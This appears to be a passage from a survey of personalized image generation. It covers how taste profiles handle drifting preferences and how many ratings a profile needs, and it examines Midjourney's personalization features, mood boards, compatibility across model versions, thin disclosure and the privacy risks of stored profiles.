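An illustration by Mo and colleagues is the closest thing in this field to a test of drift in a person's taste. They divided one user's history into successive periods, over which the preferred colours and tones gradually changed. They gave PrefGen the pictures from one period at a time, always with the prompt "a beautiful landscape", and the generated landscapes followed the colours of each period.

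Mo and colleagues take this as evidence that PrefGen can track changing preferences. But they present only example images, with no measurements, and PrefGen did not have to detect a change or decide which pictures were out of date. It received a different set of liked pictures each time and produced different results, as any method of this kind should. Its results might also differ between two sets that differed only by chance. The simulated users in PrefGen's main dataset can't provide a stricter test, because the researchers instructed them to treat their preferences as stable.

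In *PAPA*, Sarkar, Nafi and colleagues (2026) present Personalized Active Preference Alignment, which fine-tunes a diffusion model directly on live feedback. The method doesn't fit a separate reward model, because that would usually require far more data than one person supplies. They describe preferences as unknown at first and gradually uncovered through interaction. This is the problem of learning a person's taste, which would arise even if that taste never changed. Their released code is for images of handwritten digits and fashion items, which are far simpler than the pictures people request from a text-to-image model.

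No published study appears to have followed real users of a personalized generator for weeks or months to see whether their profiles still matched their taste. The psychology experiments are therefore the best available evidence on how quickly a profile would go out of date, although none of them used images generated for the people who judged them.

### When to forget old choices

The simplest way to follow a user's changing taste is to consider only their latest choices. Using fewer choices lets the generator adapt faster, but it leaves less evidence of what the user likes.

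Suppose a user picks the warmer of two images 70% of the time, and the system assumes the user prefers whichever kind won more often in the window. The user's taste then reverses, and they pick the cooler image 70% of the time.

| | Last 5 choices | Last 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of misreading a stable taste | 16% | 2% |
| New choices needed, on average, to tip the balance after a reversal | 3 | 13 |

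With the long window, the user would keep getting warm pictures for about ten choices after the reversal. The short window would give the wrong pictures about one time in six to a user whose taste never changed.

When taste drifts gradually, there is a best length in between. Let $v$ be the variance of an estimate based on one choice, and let $q$ be the variance that drift adds to the user's true weight between one choice and the next. Averaging over the last $n$ choices gives an expected squared error of about

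$$\frac{v}{n} + \frac{q\,n}{3}$$

The first term is noise, which shrinks as the window grows. The second is the error from using outdated choices, which grows with the window. Their sum is smallest at $n = \sqrt{3v/q}$.

For a near toss-up between two images that differ by one unit of warmth, $v$ is about 4. Suppose the weight on warmth typically drifts by one unit over 100 choices, so that $q = 0.01$. The best window is then about 35 choices, with a typical error of 0.48. Using only the last five choices gives an error of 0.90, and using the last 400 gives 1.16. If the same drift took 400 choices, the best window would double to about 69.

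Many methods in this field use 4 to 20 examples per person. At these rates of drift, discarding any of those examples would do more harm than good. Forgetting old examples starts to matter for people with long histories and for those who return after a long break, because taste can drift even while they make no choices.

A system can combine long and short windows by using the estimate from a user's whole history as a prior and updating it with recent choices, just as shrinkage starts a new user at the population average. One or two unusual choices then change the estimate little, but a consistent run changes it a lot. If a user has picked the warmer image 70% of the time, the probability of five cool choices in a row would be about 0.2% if nothing had changed. The run could still reflect the user's aim in that day's session, so the system should wait for a similar run in another session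 before revising the long-term profile.

A system with a written profile can forget more selectively. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an AI agent that acts on a user's behalf, keeps an explicit record of their preferences and updates it through interaction. When someone's favourite drink changes, the agent can revise that entry and keep the rest. Similarly, if Ana told an image generator that she was tired of fog, it could remove fog from her profile but keep her preference for muted colours, whereas a short window would discard the evidence for both.

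## What deployed products show

The public has been able to use taste profiles since June 2024, when Midjourney, a company that sells access to its own image generator, released a test version of a feature it calls personalization. At launch, customers had to rate 200 images before the feature would work (Dataconomy, 2024). According to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*, Midjourney reasoned that a prompt leaves much of a picture undefined. Its generator had previously filled those gaps with the combined preferences and biases of the Midjourney community. A profile fills them with one person's preferences instead.

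### How many ratings a profile needs

In the first version of Midjourney's personalization feature, users compared pairs of pictures and picked the one they preferred. After at least 200 of these ratings, they could apply their profile to any prompt by adding a short instruction. Midjourney soon extended the feature to Niji, its model for anime images, with the same minimum. Midjourney's *Personalization for Niji* estimates that 200 ratings take about five minutes, or a second and a half each.

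Midjourney lowered its minimum number of ratings to 40 in December 2024 (AlternativeTo, *Midjourney introduces a new moodboard feature & enhanced AI model customization*, 2024). Midjourney says in *Profiles and Moodboards* that a profile should be fairly stable by 200 ratings and that 2,000 will still improve it, but that users should no longer need 10,000.

These remarks are roughly what simple averaging would produce. If every rating adds the same amount of independent information, the typical error in a profile shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings:

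| Ratings | Typical error, relative to 40 ratings | Midjourney's description |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | Enough to start |
| 200 | 45% | Fairly stable |
| 2,000 | 14% | Still improves results |
| 10,000 | 6% | No longer needed in practice |

A stable profile isn't necessarily an accurate one, though, because it can settle on an incidental feature.

The minimum did not stay at 40 for every model. When Midjourney released a test version of its next model, V7, in 2025, it asked users to rate 200 images, as Ensigame reported. This time they had no choice, because V7 wouldn't run without a profile, according to niji・journey's *How do I enable Personalization?*. (niji・journey is an anime image service that the company Spellbrush develops with Midjourney.)

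Midjourney later replaced the paired comparisons on its website with a list of images that users scroll through and click. In *Personalization and Web Updates*, Midjourney says the list is faster and more accurate and spares people the anxiety of choosing between two pictures, but it gives no data on accuracy. A list can collect reactions quickly, but they are harder to interpret than choices between pairs. Someone who scrolls past a picture of a foggy cabin may dislike it, or may not have looked at it for long.

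### Separate profiles for separate purposes

Since the December 2024 update, Midjourney users can keep several named profiles and apply one or more by default. Midjourney suggests this for people who work on multiple projects or with multiple people. Separate profiles can also keep what a user wants for one task apart from their lasting taste. For example, someone designing a birthday invitation can use a bright profile kept for parties and leave their usual muted one unchanged, though they have to remember to switch.

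The same update introduced mood boards, which don't require ratings. A user uploads pictures, links to them or selects them from their own gallery, and the generator takes its style from the collection. Midjourney's *Moodboards* describes them as covering a wider aesthetic range than style references, which are meant to match the look of particular images. Midjourney says the model remixes the images in more complex ways as the collection becomes more varied.

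A mood board contains no pictures that the user rejected, so it has the same weakness as Premier's liked pictures. Someone who wants the generator to pick up only the fog would do better to add ten foggy pictures of different subjects than ten of foggy lakes.

Users can also set how strongly a board affects the result with the stylize setting, which runs from 0 to 1,000 and defaults to 100. It serves the same purpose as the slider Salehi and colleagues proposed for ViPer, and it lets users reduce the influence of an inaccurate profile without discarding it.

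The board generates a new code whenever someone adds or removes a picture, and the old codes keep working. A user whose taste has changed can run the same prompt with an old code and a new one to see which version they now prefer, a comparison that few of the research systems make this simple.

### When the model changes

A profile stored as an embedding works only with a network trained to use it. If a company trains a new generator, the same numbers could have a different effect or none. Early Midjourney profiles had this limitation. In 2025, niji・journey told users they could blend profiles only if they all came from the same model.

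Midjourney's V8 model entered the European market on 17 March 2026, according to the company's *Public Summary of Training Content*. In *V8 Alpha*, its announcement of the test version, Midjourney promised support for V7 profiles and mood boards. The company was still working on V8's default look at the time, and it urged users to rely on personalization and raise the stylize setting to its maximum of 1,000.

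By late July 2026, Midjourney's help pages referred to a further update, V8.2. Midjourney says in *Version 8.2* that personalization now captures a user's taste much better, especially for people with many ratings, and that new profiles draw on a larger and improved pool of images. According to its help page *Using the Website*, V8.2 is compatible with a user's global V7 profile, which is the general profile rather than one the user creates and names for a particular purpose.

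Compatibility means that the new model accepts the old profile, not that its pictures will suit the user equally well. Suppose Ana likes a colour saturation of 4 on a scale of 10, and the old model's pictures average 7. A profile that stores her taste as a correction would hold −3. If the new model's pictures average 5, the same correction lowers them to 2, which is too pale for her. A profile that stores her preferred level of 4 would still work, as would one that the company recalculates from her original ratings, provided it has kept them and knows how the new model responds.

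Midjourney hasn't said how it carries profiles over, but it encourages people to try both old and new profiles with V8.2. This is sensible advice if the company can't predict which will work better for a given user.

### What Midjourney has disclosed

Midjourney has said much more about what its profiles do than about how they work. It says that personalization for Niji changes all the elements of a picture to suit the user, not only the style. By the narrower definition of taste, this is a concern, because those changes could include adding things the user didn't request, such as a dragon in a kitchen.

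The company doesn't appear to have published how it turns ratings into a profile or which part of the generator the profile affects. Users can switch profiles with each prompt and blend several at once, so a full copy of the generator for each customer is very unlikely. Either an embedding like PPD's or a small set of added weights would fit this behavior. The code that a user adds to a prompt is probably only a label for the profile, because one that niji・journey printed in 2024 has seven characters, and seven letters or digits can hold only about 36 bits.

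Midjourney has voluntarily said little about its training data. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report* scored the company zero on disclosing how it acquires data. Midjourney has since disclosed a little more to meet legal requirements. Its *AB2013 Documentation* (2026), a disclosure under a California law, lists users' ratings and preferences among the training data, and the summary for European regulators also lists preference data.

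A customer's ratings can both build that person's profile and improve the model for everyone, but the most useful pictures to show for one purpose may not be the most useful for the other. Once a profile records a preference for muted colours, another choice between a muted picture and a saturated one adds almost nothing to it. The company might still want the customer's answer if it is trying to learn which of two versions of its model people prefer. Midjourney hasn't explained how it chooses the pictures, so users can't tell how much of their effort goes into their own profile.

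### Reference images and customer groups

Other commercial tools adapt a picture's style without learning about the user. Google Cloud's *Style customization* documents one such tool for the Imagen 3 model. A user can supply a simple mosaic as a reference, for example, and ask for the New York skyline in that style. This can suit someone who already has an example of what they want. But the tool takes the style only from the picture in the request, so it has no taste profile to apply to the next prompt.

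Businesses can also fine-tune a generator for their own customers, and fal.ai, which hosts image models, has offered this as a service. This fits the model to a group, so two customers who type the same prompt will still get the same kind of picture. It may suit them better than a general model, because a business's customers probably have more in common with one another than with the general public.

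### What customers' behaviour can show

Midjourney's experience indicates that people will supply enough ratings for these methods. Its remark that users no longer need 10,000 ratings suggests that some had made about that many, which would take more than four hours at a second and a half each.

Users' willingness to rate images is weaker evidence that the profiles work. V7 users had to create a profile, and Midjourney sometimes rewards people who rate images with extra computing time for making their own. Some people may also enjoy looking through the pictures.

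Published trials add little evidence. In Tom's Guide's *I just tried Midjourney's new 'Personalize' feature*, a journalist ran each of five prompts once with personalization and once without. The difference was often small, and the journalist concluded the profile needed more ratings. But one pair of pictures per prompt isn't enough to distinguish the effect of a profile from the ordinary variation between two runs.

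Midjourney's profile codes would make it easy to test whether people prefer images made with their own profile to images made with someone else's. According to its help page for an earlier model, users could apply another person's profile by adding that person's code to a prompt. Two friends could exchange codes, generate the same prompts with each profile and with none, and rank the pictures without knowing which was which. Twenty prompts would be enough for them to notice a large effect like ViPer's. Reliably detecting an advantage as small as PAMELA's, about 54% to 46%, would take roughly 1,200 comparisons, which is too many for two friends, though a company with many customers could collect them.

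No one, including Midjourney, appears to have published such a test, so we can't tell how much of customers' satisfaction comes from the images matching their own taste. Midjourney also claims that V8.2 understands taste much better, but its announcement contains no measurements to support this.

### What a stored taste could reveal

A taste profile is information about a person, and embeddings built from a few choices can help identify who made those choices. The profile may also suggest things they never meant to disclose. If Ana's profile adds religious symbols to neutral prompts, or consistently makes people in pictures look a certain way, someone might draw conclusions about her beliefs or her sexuality. Those conclusions could be wrong, because the profile may have picked up an incidental feature, but they can harm her even then. niji・journey itself raised a commercial version of this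 worry in *Introducing Personalization!* (2024), where it speculated about advertisers exploiting what a person likes to look at.

Strangers may be able to learn something about a Midjourney user's taste without access to the company's servers. Images on the site are public by default, and clicking on one reveals its creator, prompt and settings. niji・journey's app lets people who like an image save a snapshot of the profiles behind it and use them in their own work. The snapshot doesn't expose the original ratings, but anyone who can apply a profile can run plain prompts such as "a person" or "a room" and see what it adds. Subscribers to the more expensive plans can use a stealth mode, in which Midjourney promises to make its best efforts not to publish their images.

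Midjourney also uses profiles to choose other people's images for its "For You" feed, which relies mostly on the user's global profile. According to niji・journey, liking images shifts that profile slightly, so a user who likes what the feed shows may strengthen the preferences the feed was based on.

Midjourney's *Privacy Policy* (2025) states, in a form for California residents, that the company collects and discloses inferences that could go into a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends or attitudes. The wording follows a standard legal category, so it isn't evidence that Midjourney analyses anyone's psychology. The entry doesn't name the recipients. Midjourney revised the policy in September 2026, but ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, recorded no change to this entry.

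Midjourney says in its *Data Deletion and Privacy FAQ* (2026) that it doesn't sell personal data, that users can request an export of their data, and that it deletes an account and the associated data within 30 days of a request. The FAQ doesn't mention taste profiles, so it's unclear whether an export includes the learned profile or only the data used to build it. It also doesn't cover what happens to models that have already learned from a departing user's ratings.

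Deleting a mood board can have less effect than users expect. The board disappears from their list, but every code they have already made from it keeps working, so anyone who has copied a code could presumably keep using that style.

A user can look through a mood board and remove a picture that no longer represents their taste. A profile learned from hundreds of ratings is harder to inspect, because the user sees only its effect on new images. A written list of preferences like ViPer's would give the user more control, because they could delete a single entry.
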